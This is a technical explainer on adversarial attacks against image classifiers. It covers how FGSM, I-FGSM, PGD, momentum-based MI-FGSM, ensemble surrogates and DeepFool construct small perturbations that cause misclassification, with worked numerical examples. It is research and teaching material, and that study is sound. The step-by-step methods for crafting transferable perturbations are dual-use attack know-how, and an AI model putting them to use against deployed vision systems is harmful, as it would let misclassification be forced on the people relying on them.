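# MI-FGSM and DeepFool: how the two adversarial attacks work and how they differ from fast gradient attacks

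## Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In an image, the alteration, or perturbation, can be too faint to notice. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reprint the best-known case, in which a network labels an altered photograph a gibbon although any person would call it a panda. The name goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who found such inputs for every network they studied. They also found that an image altered to fool one network sometimes fools another, even one with a different number of layers or a different training set.

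Their search procedure was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced a much faster one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard criticised FGSM as a coarse approximation and proposed an algorithm that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It repeatedly projects the image onto an estimate of the nearest boundary between classes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio repeated FGSM in small steps, which gives I-FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues added momentum, a running sum of past gradients, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) and called the result MI-FGSM.

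### Scores, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x, and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible class. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so they can be read as probabilities.

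Training lowers a loss, J(x, y), which measures how badly the network does on image x with true label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. It is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. During training, backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to differentiate with respect to the pixels. This gives the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y), which contains one number per pixel value. The number is positive if raising that value raises the loss and negative if lowering it does.

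Computing this gradient requires the network's weights. An attack with full access to the model it targets, the victim model, is a white-box attack. An attacker without that access can compute the gradient on a different network, the surrogate model, and try the finished image on the victim in the hope that it fools both. This is a transfer attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transfer attacks, which need no queries to the victim, from black-box methods that query it for scores or labels while building the image.

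An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must predict a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance.

### ImageNet and the size of a perturbation

Researchers usually test large image classifiers on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version they have used since 2012, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack can succeed by getting the network to confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues found such errors uninteresting and wrote a targeted variant of I-FGSM that pushes each image toward the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

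Digital images usually store each colour value of a pixel as an integer from 0 to 255. Many papers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 16 in one paper and ε = 16/255 (about 0.063) in another are the same budget. ε = 16 has become a convention on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues went no higher because changes up to that size look like slight noise, if viewers notice them at all, yet already cause many errors. Ten years later, Wang and colleagues still list 16/255 as common practice, with ten steps for untargeted attacks.

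A budget only means something together with a norm, a rule for turning a whole perturbation δ into one number:

- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Shifting every value by 16/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.063 and an ℓ2 norm of about 32, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The single-value change is therefore larger under ℓ∞ but far smaller under ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best. FGSM and its descendants normally use ℓ∞, while DeepFool in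 its original form uses ℓ2, so a claim that one attack's perturbations are "smaller" needs to specify the norm.

### Two optimisation problems

Dong and colleagues and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set their attacks different problems. Written with the same symbols, they look like this:

| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) |
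| The attacker requires | a perturbation no larger than ε | a changed label |
| The attacker hopes for | a changed label | a small perturbation |
| Usual measurement | success rate at ε | average size of the perturbation |
| Methods | FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM | DeepFool |

The minimum-norm problem is the older of the two. Szegedy and colleagues posed it in a targeted form, as finding the closest image that the network puts in a chosen class, and approximated the answer with a general-purpose optimiser. The benchmark *AttackBench* (2024) calls the other category fixed-budget attacks, which it defines as those that find a perturbation within a maximum ε.

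The fixed-budget problem maximizes the loss without requiring the predicted label to change. A higher loss means a lower probability for the true class, but the prediction changes only when another class becomes more probable. Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their methods guarantees a misclassified image. If the label changes early, a fixed-budget attack keeps raising the loss until it has used all its steps, so the final image may lie well past the decision boundary.

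That surplus makes it harder to measure the distance to the boundary, but it probably helps a transfer attack. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks learning similar decision boundaries around a given image. Because these boundaries are not identical, the victim model may still correctly classify an image that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary.

### FGSM: one step

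Goodfellow and colleagues obtained FGSM by replacing the loss with its linear approximation at the original image:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇ₓJ(x, y) · δ

The last term is a sum with one product per pixel value, and the ℓ∞ budget restricts each value separately. The best choice is therefore easy to find. Where the derivative is positive, raise the pixel value by the full ε; where it is negative, lower it by ε. In one formula:

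x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attack uses only the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes. Changing a pixel value with a small derivative has little effect on the loss, but the attack still changes it by the full amount allowed, because any unused change cannot be transferred to another pixel value. The attack requires only one gradient computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, a sign perturbation of size ε shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. An image has hundreds of thousands of inputs, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. In their ImageNet demonstration on the GoogLeNet network, ε was 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit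 image after the network's conversion of pixel values.

A classifier with two inputs shows the mechanics. Let

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

and let the label be positive when f is above zero and negative when it is below. One can think of f as the difference between two logits, so that the decision boundary is the line f = 0. The starting point is x = (2, 1), where f = 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, and the correct label is positive.

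With the cross-entropy loss for this label, J = log(1 + e^(−f)), the gradient at the starting point is about (−0.020, −0.027). These numbers are tiny because the classifier is already confident. FGSM keeps only the signs, (−1, −1), and moves both coordinates down by ε:

x′ = (2 − ε, 1 − ε), f(x′) = 5 − 7ε

With ε = 0.5 the attack reaches (1.5, 0.5), where f = 1.5, and fails. With ε = 1 it reaches (1, 0), where f = −2, and succeeds, but moves farther than needed. It reaches the boundary at ε = 5/7, about 0.714, at the point (9/7, 2/7), and any larger ε changes the label. No perturbation with a smaller ℓ∞ norm can reach the boundary, since changing each coordinate by at most ε lowers f by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The ℓ2 length of the move to the boundary is 5√2/7, or about 1.01.

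FGSM solves its problem exactly here because f is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, a linear classifier for which FGSM gives the most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ box.

### How far the linear approximation holds

A deep network is not linear, so the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. If the loss curves within a distance ε of x, the gradient signs computed at x may be wrong by the end of the step.

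On ImageNet, FGSM gains little from a larger budget ε. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an error rate between 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32. If the loss on each image kept rising steadily along the original direction, a budget sixteen times larger should cause many more errors.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested this more directly in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Using 1,000 random test images and Inception v3, a common ImageNet classifier, they compared an iterative attack with a one-step attack, a close relative of FGSM that steps toward the least likely class. They measured the cosine similarity of the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged only 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on a version adversarially trained with one-step examples. The one-step attack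 reached 19% of the best loss found by the iterative attack on the ordinary network, and 7% on the adversarially trained one.

The second network's average gradient was larger, 0.17 against 0.10, so the network was not simply flatter around the images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training against one-step attacks had produced sharp curvature close to the data points, so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. The network withstood the one-step attack even though adversarial examples still existed within the same budget. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient moved the attack out of the curved region and made it markedly stronger.

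*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and behave linearly inside each one. The linear explanation implies that an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. It concludes that the premise is false.

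That is strong evidence against near-linearity as an explanation for why adversarial examples exist, but much weaker evidence against FGSM as an attack. FGSM only needs the loss to end up high enough, and the loss can rise overall even if it passes through many linear pieces. Still, the gradient changes from piece to piece, which is a good reason to compute it more than once.

### I-FGSM and PGD: many steps

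I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues called the basic iterative method (BIM), does exactly this:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Each step changes every pixel value by a small amount α, and the next step uses the gradient at the new point. If a value moves more than ε from the original, Clip sets it to the nearest value within ε. Clip also keeps all values between 0 and 255. The linear approximation now has to hold only over a distance α at a time.

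Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 on the 0–255 scale and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to reach the edge of the ε budget without too much computation. Dong and colleagues instead set α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. With ε = 16 and ten steps, each step is 1.6. The steps add up to at most 16, so clipping to the ε budget has no effect.

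Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))), x₀ = a random point within the budget

Here Π is the projection onto the set of allowed images, which maps an image to the nearest allowed one. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the same as clipping to within ε, so PGD and I-FGSM share their update rule. They differ in that PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the best result.

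Mądry and colleagues used those restarts to study the loss around an image. They needed to know whether the attack was reliable enough for adversarial training, which they treat as a min-max problem. The attack maximises the loss over perturbations, and training minimises that maximum over the weights. For five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does, though they allow that isolated higher peaks may exist. The images they tested were far smaller than ImageNet's.

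In the two-input example, all three attacks lead to the same point because the gradient has the signs (−1, −1) everywhere. FGSM reaches this corner of the perturbation budget in one step, I-FGSM moves to it in a straight line, and PGD ends there if it takes enough steps. Any differences between the three attacks on a real network come from the curvature of its loss.

### Why repetition can fit the perturbation to one model

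The many distant maxima have similar losses on the model under attack, so they are about equally good there, but they may not be equally good in a transfer attack, because the second model's loss has a different shape.

I-FGSM is greedy. At each step it moves in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest at that point, regardless of earlier steps. That direction depends partly on features that other networks trained on the same task have also learned, and partly on peculiarities of the surrogate's own weights. Each new gradient gives the attack another chance to exploit those peculiarities. Exploiting them raises the surrogate's loss just as exploiting shared features does, so I-FGSM does not select for a maximum that two models share.

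In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM images transferred more often than images from iterative attacks between two copies of Inception v3, which differed in their random initialisation and the order of their training images. At ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM images that fooled the first copy also fooled the second, compared with 46% for I-FGSM and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods may overfit to specific network parameters, but said they had not investigated this further.

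Those percentages count only images that had already fooled the surrogate, which I-FGSM fools more often than FGSM does. Over all the images, the second copy's error rate was nearly the same for both attacks, at 52% with FGSM and 51% with I-FGSM. Under the stricter top-5 criterion, which counts an error only when the correct class is missing from the network's five best guesses, the rates were 28% with FGSM and 17% with I-FGSM. In these tests, the extra steps therefore made the attack much more effective on the surrogate but no more effective on the second copy.

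Dong and colleagues explain the dilemma by saying that a single step "underfits" the surrogate, because the linear assumption breaks down over a large distance, while greedy repetition "overfits" it, because the image falls into a poor local maximum specific to that model. This explanation is plausible but fairly loose, since neither paper measures how much of a perturbation is specific to one network. Dong and colleagues offer indirect evidence for it. When they had each step follow an accumulated gradient instead of the current one, the images transferred better.

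## How MI-FGSM works

MI-FGSM steps along the sign of a weighted sum of all the gradients computed so far, whereas I-FGSM uses the sign of only the current gradient. Like I-FGSM, it computes one gradient per step, but it also stores one extra array the size of the image.

In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) trace the weighted sum to Polyak's heavy-ball method in numerical optimisation. This method treats the moving point as if it had mass, so it keeps part of its earlier velocity at each new step.

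### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Set the step size to α = ε/T.
2. Start at the original image, x₀ = x, with the accumulated gradient g₀ = 0.
3. Compute the gradient ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) at the current image.
4. Update the accumulated gradient: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁
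5. Move the image: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)
6. After T rounds of steps 3 to 5, return x_T.

The ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ in step 4 is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Later transfer attacks generally use T = 10 and μ = 1, according to *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024).

Step 5 discards the size of the accumulated gradient, so momentum affects only the direction of each step. In the heavy-ball method, each step is instead the accumulated gradient multiplied by the step size, so a run of similar gradients produces longer and longer steps.

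Each step changes a pixel value by at most α = ε/T, so the total perturbation stays within the budget ε without clipping. The same is true of I-FGSM with this step size. However, pixel values can still leave the valid range. With ε = 16, for example, a value of 250 could rise to 266. The version in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) therefore clips the image to the valid range after every step.

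Software libraries often let the user set α separately. Torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, defaults to ten steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. ARES, from a machine-learning group at Tsinghua University, defaults to twenty steps of 1/255 under a budget of 4/255. In both, the steps could add up to 20/255, so the code must clip the perturbation back to the budget after each step. Anyone comparing MI-FGSM results from two papers should check how each one set α.

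Tao and colleagues point out that tying α to T prevents the attacker from trying different numbers of steps within a single run. An image taken after ten steps of a twenty-step run has used at most half of its budget. To get a ten-step image that can use the full budget, the attacker has to start again with steps twice as long.

### Why each gradient is normalised

Dong and colleagues normalise the gradients because they noticed that gradient size varies between iterations, and the largest gradients in a sum can outweigh the rest. I-FGSM does not need normalisation, because dividing a gradient by a positive number leaves its signs unchanged.

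The two-input classifier from the previous section, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, shows how large this variation can be. At the starting point (2, 1), the classifier is confidently correct and the loss gradient is about (−0.020, −0.027). At (1, 0), where it misclassifies the input, the gradient is about (−2.64, −3.52). Both gradients point in the same direction, but the second is about 130 times larger. If MI-FGSM added raw gradients, those from the first few steps would have little effect once the loss began to rise, and the attack would behave much like I-FGSM. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm turns both gradients into (−3/7, −4/7), which gives them equal weight.

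After normalisation, the absolute values of a gradient's entries add up to one, so each entry is one pixel value's signed share of the gradient. Torchattacks divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum. This multiplies the normalised gradient at every step by the same factor, the number of pixel values, so the accumulated gradient has the same signs either way. ARES adds 10⁻¹⁶ to the ℓ1 norm before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero when a network is so confident that the computed gradient is zero.

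### What the decay factor does

Let ĝₜ stand for the normalised gradient at step t. Writing out the update in full gives

gₜ₊₁ = ĝₜ + μ · ĝₜ₋₁ + μ² · ĝₜ₋₂ + … + μᵗ · ĝ₀

With μ = 0, MI-FGSM uses only the newest gradient. Normalising doesn't change the gradient's signs, so the attack is the same as I-FGSM. With μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps earlier has one eighth the weight of the newest. With μ = 1, there is no decay and all the normalised gradients count equally. With μ above 1, the oldest gradients count most. The first step is the same for every μ because there are no earlier gradients to accumulate, and with T = 1 the attack reduces to FGSM.

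At μ = 1, the attack's direction becomes harder to change with each step. The new gradient makes up half of the total weight at the second step but only a tenth at the tenth. If a pixel value's share of the gradient has averaged 0.00001 in the upward direction over nine steps, the tenth step lowers the pixel value only if its share of the new gradient is more than 0.00009 in the downward direction. A smaller μ would let the attack respond faster to new gradients, because the old ones would fade.

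### A worked example

In this example, the image has two pixel values, and the attack uses T = 4 and μ = 1, so α = ε/4. The four normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4), (−0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.9). The table gives the total change to the image after each step.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM: total change | MI-FGSM: accumulated gradient | MI-FGSM: total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
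| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (α, α) | (0.6, 0.4) | (α, α) |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (0, 2α) | (0.4, 1.2) | (2α, 2α) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (α, 3α) | (0.9, 1.7) | (3α, 3α) |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0.9) | (0, 4α) | (0.8, 2.6) | (4α, 4α) |

The second pixel's gradient is always positive, so both attacks raise that pixel by the full budget. The first pixel's gradient alternates in sign, and its two positive values are much larger than its two negative ones. I-FGSM ignores this difference in size and moves the first pixel up, down, up and down by equal amounts. The pixel returns to its starting value, and the attack ends at (0, ε). In MI-FGSM, the accumulated value for the first pixel falls at the second and fourth steps but stays positive, so every step raises the pixel and the attack ends at (ε, ε).

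A smaller decay factor might have given a different result. After the second step, the accumulated value for the first pixel is 0.6μ − 0.2, which is positive only if μ is greater than 1/3. In this example, MI-FGSM would take the same steps as I-FGSM with μ = 0.2, and the same steps with μ = 0.5 as with μ = 1.

The example is simplified in that it uses the same gradients for both attacks at every step. On a real network, the attacks would still compute the same second gradient, because they are at the same point after the first step. Their later gradients would differ because the second step takes them to different points.

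Momentum reduces how much the attack raises the surrogate's loss, at least in the short run. At the second step, the linear approximation predicts that I-FGSM raises the loss in proportion to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, the most that a step of this size can achieve. MI-FGSM moves the first pixel against its current gradient, so its predicted gain is only −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Accepting this smaller immediate gain makes sense only if keeping a steadier direction leads to a better adversarial example.

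### ℓ2 budgets and targeted attacks

For an ℓ2 budget, Dong and colleagues replace the sign with division by the ℓ2 norm:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

This version is called MI-FGM, without the S for "sign". Each step has ℓ2 length α = ε/T, so T steps cannot move the image more than ε from the original, even if they all point the same way. The relative sizes of the accumulated entries now affect how much each pixel changes. With the gradients from the example, the first step would change the two pixels by about 0.83α and 0.55α, whereas the sign version changes both by α.

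An ℓ2 budget has to grow with the size of the image to be comparable with an ℓ∞ budget. Dong and colleagues use 16√N for an image with N pixel values, which is the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by 16. This budget permits every perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 16 permits, and also some that change a few values by far more than 16.

The targeted version lowers the loss computed for the chosen class y* instead of raising the loss for the true class:

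gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dong and colleagues' formula for the accumulated gradient in the targeted attack has J(xₜ, y*) in the numerator, without the gradient symbol ∇ₓ. This must be a misprint. The loss is a single positive number, so adding it to every entry would make the whole accumulated gradient positive, and the attack would darken the image evenly whatever the target. Torchattacks implements the targeted version by reversing the sign of the loss and keeping the plus sign in the image update, which gives the same steps as the corrected formula.

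### Attacking several models at once

An attacker with several surrogates can look for one perturbation that fools all of them. Following earlier work by Liu and colleagues, Dong and colleagues reason that such a perturbation may capture a direction that works against models in general. Their ensemble attack combines the surrogates into one loss, computes its gradient at each step and otherwise runs MI-FGSM unchanged. Each step runs every surrogate forwards and backwards, so the amount of computation grows with the number of surrogates.

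The attacker can combine the models at three points in the calculation. Let model k have logits lₖ, probabilities pₖ, loss Jₖ and weight wₖ, with weights that add up to one:

- averaging logits: compute Σ wₖlₖ, apply softmax once and take the cross-entropy loss;
- averaging probabilities: apply softmax in each model, compute Σ wₖpₖ and take the negative logarithm of the result for the true class;
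- averaging losses: compute each model's loss separately and take Σ wₖJₖ.

*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) credits Liu and colleagues with averaging probabilities, and Dong and colleagues with averaging logits and averaging losses. Dong and colleagues recommend averaging logits, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) adopts this method because it is simple and effective.

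The choice determines how much each surrogate contributes to the gradient. Consider two equally weighted models and two classes. A model's margin is the true class's logit minus the other logit, and the attack is meant to push both models' margins below zero. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.99. Model B gives it 0.6 at first and 0.1 once the attack has fooled it. The table shows how sensitive the combined loss is to a small reduction in each margin.

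| Probability of the true class in model B | Averaging losses | Averaging probabilities | Averaging logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A 0.005, B 0.200 | A 0.006, B 0.151 | A 0.038, B 0.038 |
| 0.1 | A 0.005, B 0.450 | A 0.009, B 0.083 | A 0.116, B 0.116 |

When the attacker averages losses, model B has 40 times the influence of model A at first and 90 times once the attack has fooled B. The attack therefore mostly makes B more wrong and barely affects A. Averaging probabilities also gives B more influence, about 24 times A's at first, but this falls to about 9 times once B is wrong. Averaging logits gives the two margins equal influence throughout.

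*Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, the first version of Dong and colleagues' paper, makes this argument with a drawing of an image that lies closer to one model's decision boundary than to another's. Averaging the models' losses or probabilities pulls the perturbation toward the nearer boundary. In the drawing, only the direction from averaged logits crosses both boundaries. Dong and colleagues conclude that treating the models equally makes the attack stronger.

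The equality applies only to the margins, so a network whose logits respond more sharply to pixel changes still contributes more to the final gradient. The attack can also fool the combined classifier without fooling every model in it. If one model's margin is 4 and the other's is −5, the average is −0.5 and the combined classifier is wrong, but the first model still gives the true class a probability of 0.98.

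Some algebra shows another difference between logits and losses. A model's logits equal the logarithms of its probabilities, apart from a constant that softmax removes. It follows that

loss from averaged logits = average loss + log Z, where Z = Σ_c Πₖ pₖ(c)^(wₖ)

The sum runs over the classes c and the product over the models. Z equals 1 when all the models give identical probabilities and is smaller when they disagree, which makes log Z negative. For a given average loss, the loss from averaged logits is therefore highest when the models agree. Maximising this loss favours perturbations that make the surrogates wrong in the same way, which may be useful if the victim model resembles them.

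Zhang and colleagues also describe a sequential scheme that attacks one surrogate at a time without combining the surrogates' outputs. This suits MI-FGSM because the algorithm normalises each gradient before adding it to the accumulated gradient, so a confident model with a tiny gradient gets as much total weight as any other. With μ = 1, this accumulation averages the gradients across models.

### Why the authors expected the images to transfer

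Dong and colleagues attributed I-FGSM's weakness to overfitting to the surrogate. Their main argument for momentum starts from its standard benefits in optimisation, where it steadies the direction of the updates and carries the search past small humps and poor local maxima.

Dong and colleagues connect this with transfer through the decision boundaries of different networks, which are similar but not identical. A network may have small exceptional regions near an image where it makes an error that other networks do not. Dong and colleagues equate these regions with the poor local maxima of the loss, where I-FGSM can easily get trapped. They expect an attack with a steadier direction to pass through such a region and continue toward errors that several networks share.

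As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations in attacks on Inc-v3 (Inception v3), averaged over 1,000 images, and found that it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. This confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but that is expected, since an accumulated sum changes slowly almost by construction. The measurement does not establish that the steadier direction makes the images transfer, or that the attack escaped from any exceptional region.

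The argument also depends on what "poor" means. Like I-FGSM, MI-FGSM does not select for maxima that other networks share, so momentum can help only if errors peculiar to the surrogate affect its gradients differently from shared errors. For example, shared features might push a pixel in the same direction at every step, while peculiarities of the surrogate push it back and forth. Over T steps with μ = 1, the consistent part of the sum grows in proportion to T. If the fluctuating part were independent from step to step, it would grow only in proportion to √T, so ten steps would improve the ratio between them by a factor of about three. Gradients at neighbouring points are probably not independent, so the real gain is probably smaller.

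Dong and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. Steps that keep the same direction cancel less often, so the perturbation has a larger ℓ2 norm, which may help it transfer. In the worked example, both attacks reach the same ℓ∞ norm, ε, but MI-FGSM's perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of √2 · ε, 41% more than I-FGSM's. On this explanation, momentum helps because it uses more of the perturbation budget, whether or not it finds a better direction. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require comparing the attacks at equal ℓ2 norm as well as equal ε.

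Their last argument is an analogy between crafting an adversarial image and training a network. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit a set of examples, and the network generalises if it also does well on examples it has not seen. Similarly, an attack adjusts an image's pixels to fool a set of models, and the image transfers if it also fools models the attacker did not use. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compare the adversarial example to the trained parameters, the white-box model to the training set and the black-box model to the test set.

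In this analogy, Dong and colleagues' ensemble of surrogates corresponds to more training data, and momentum to a better optimiser. The analogy also suggests new attacks, since any technique that helps networks generalise might also help adversarial images transfer. Yin and colleagues used it to justify an attack that uses Adam, a popular training algorithm that also tracks the squares of past gradients.

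The analogy is a weak explanation of why momentum helps, though. Networks usually train on small random batches of data, so each gradient is a noisy estimate, and momentum averages out some of the noise. An attack on a single fixed surrogate computes its gradients exactly, and they vary only because the image changes. The analogy gives no reason to think that averaging over this variation favours errors that other models share. An attack on one surrogate also corresponds to training on a single example, where nobody would expect a better optimiser to prevent overfitting. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues still described theoretical work on how the optimisation scheme affects transfer as limited.

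## How DeepFool works

DeepFool needs no budget ε. At each step, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just far enough to reach it, stopping as soon as the predicted label changes. The sum of the moves is its approximate solution to the minimum-norm problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived the method for a linear classifier with two classes, where one step gives the exact solution, and then extended it to nonlinear classifiers and to more than two classes.

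### A straight boundary between two classes

Take a classifier that computes a single number, f(x) = w · x + b, and predicts the positive class when f is above zero. Its decision boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0. A perturbation r reaches that surface when w · r = −f(x). The size of w · r is never more than ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so r must have a length of at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Only one perturbation is that short, and it runs parallel to w, at right angles to the boundary:

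r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

This is the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary. In the running example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and x = (2, 1), so f = 5, w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖₂ = 5. The projection is

r = −(5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8)

DeepFool's step has length 1 and leads to (1.4, 0.2), where f = 0. FGSM's step to the same boundary was only slightly longer, with an ℓ2 length of 1.01. The two weights are nearly equal, so changing both inputs by the same amount is almost the most direct way to reach the boundary.

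In an image, the weights can be much less equal. Suppose that 1% of the pixel values have equally large derivatives and the other 99% have derivatives close to zero. FGSM changes all the pixel values by the same amount, while the projection barely changes the 99%. FGSM's move to the boundary is then about ten times as long as the projection's in the ℓ2 norm.

### A curved boundary

A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so one projection is generally not enough. DeepFool replaces f with its linear approximation at the current image xᵢ, projects onto the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new image:

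rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂², xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ

The loop ends when f changes sign, and the perturbation is the sum of all the rᵢ. With a single input variable, this is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with more variables it is still a form of Newton's method and also amounts to gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size.

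The function f(x) = x² − 2 has its boundary at √2, about 1.414214. Starting from x = 2, where the label is positive, the steps are:

| Step | x | f(x) | Slope of f | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 3 | −0.0833 |
| 3 | 1.4167 | 0.0069 | 2.8333 | −0.0025 |

The distance to the boundary falls from 0.586 to 0.086 after the first move, to 0.0025 after the second, and to 0.000002 after the third. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool was similarly quick on real networks, needing fewer than three iterations. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports that DeepFool typically needs fewer than four on state-of-the-art image classifiers.

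However, x never gets past √2. The curve x² − 2 bends upwards, so every tangent lies below it, and f is still slightly positive where the tangent reaches zero. In exact arithmetic the loop would run forever without changing the label.

If DeepFool starts on the other side of the boundary, it overshoots instead. At x = 1, f is −1 and the slope is 2, so the first move is +0.5. This takes x to 1.5, where f is positive and the label has changed, so DeepFool stops. The boundary was 0.414 away, so the move was 21% longer than necessary.

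When DeepFool's perturbation changes the label, its length is an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, because it can't be shorter than the shortest perturbation that does so. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes this for minimum-norm attacks in general. A single linearised step, however, can be shorter or longer than the true distance. In the example, the first step from x = 2 is 0.5 when the true distance is 0.586, and the first step from x = 1 is 0.5 when the true distance is 0.414. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Jiang and colleagues that uses one step of a simplified targeted version of DeepFool to estimate distance with little computation.

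### The overshoot

To cross the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. In the example that starts at x = 2, the first two moves add up to −0.5833. Multiplying by 1.02 gives −0.595 and takes x to 1.405, where f is −0.026 and the label has changed. The total change is 1.6% larger than the minimum.

DeepFool needs the overshoot for linear classifiers too, because an exact projection ends on the boundary, where the two classes tie. In the two-input example, the stretched perturbation is (−0.612, −0.816), which lowers f to −0.1.

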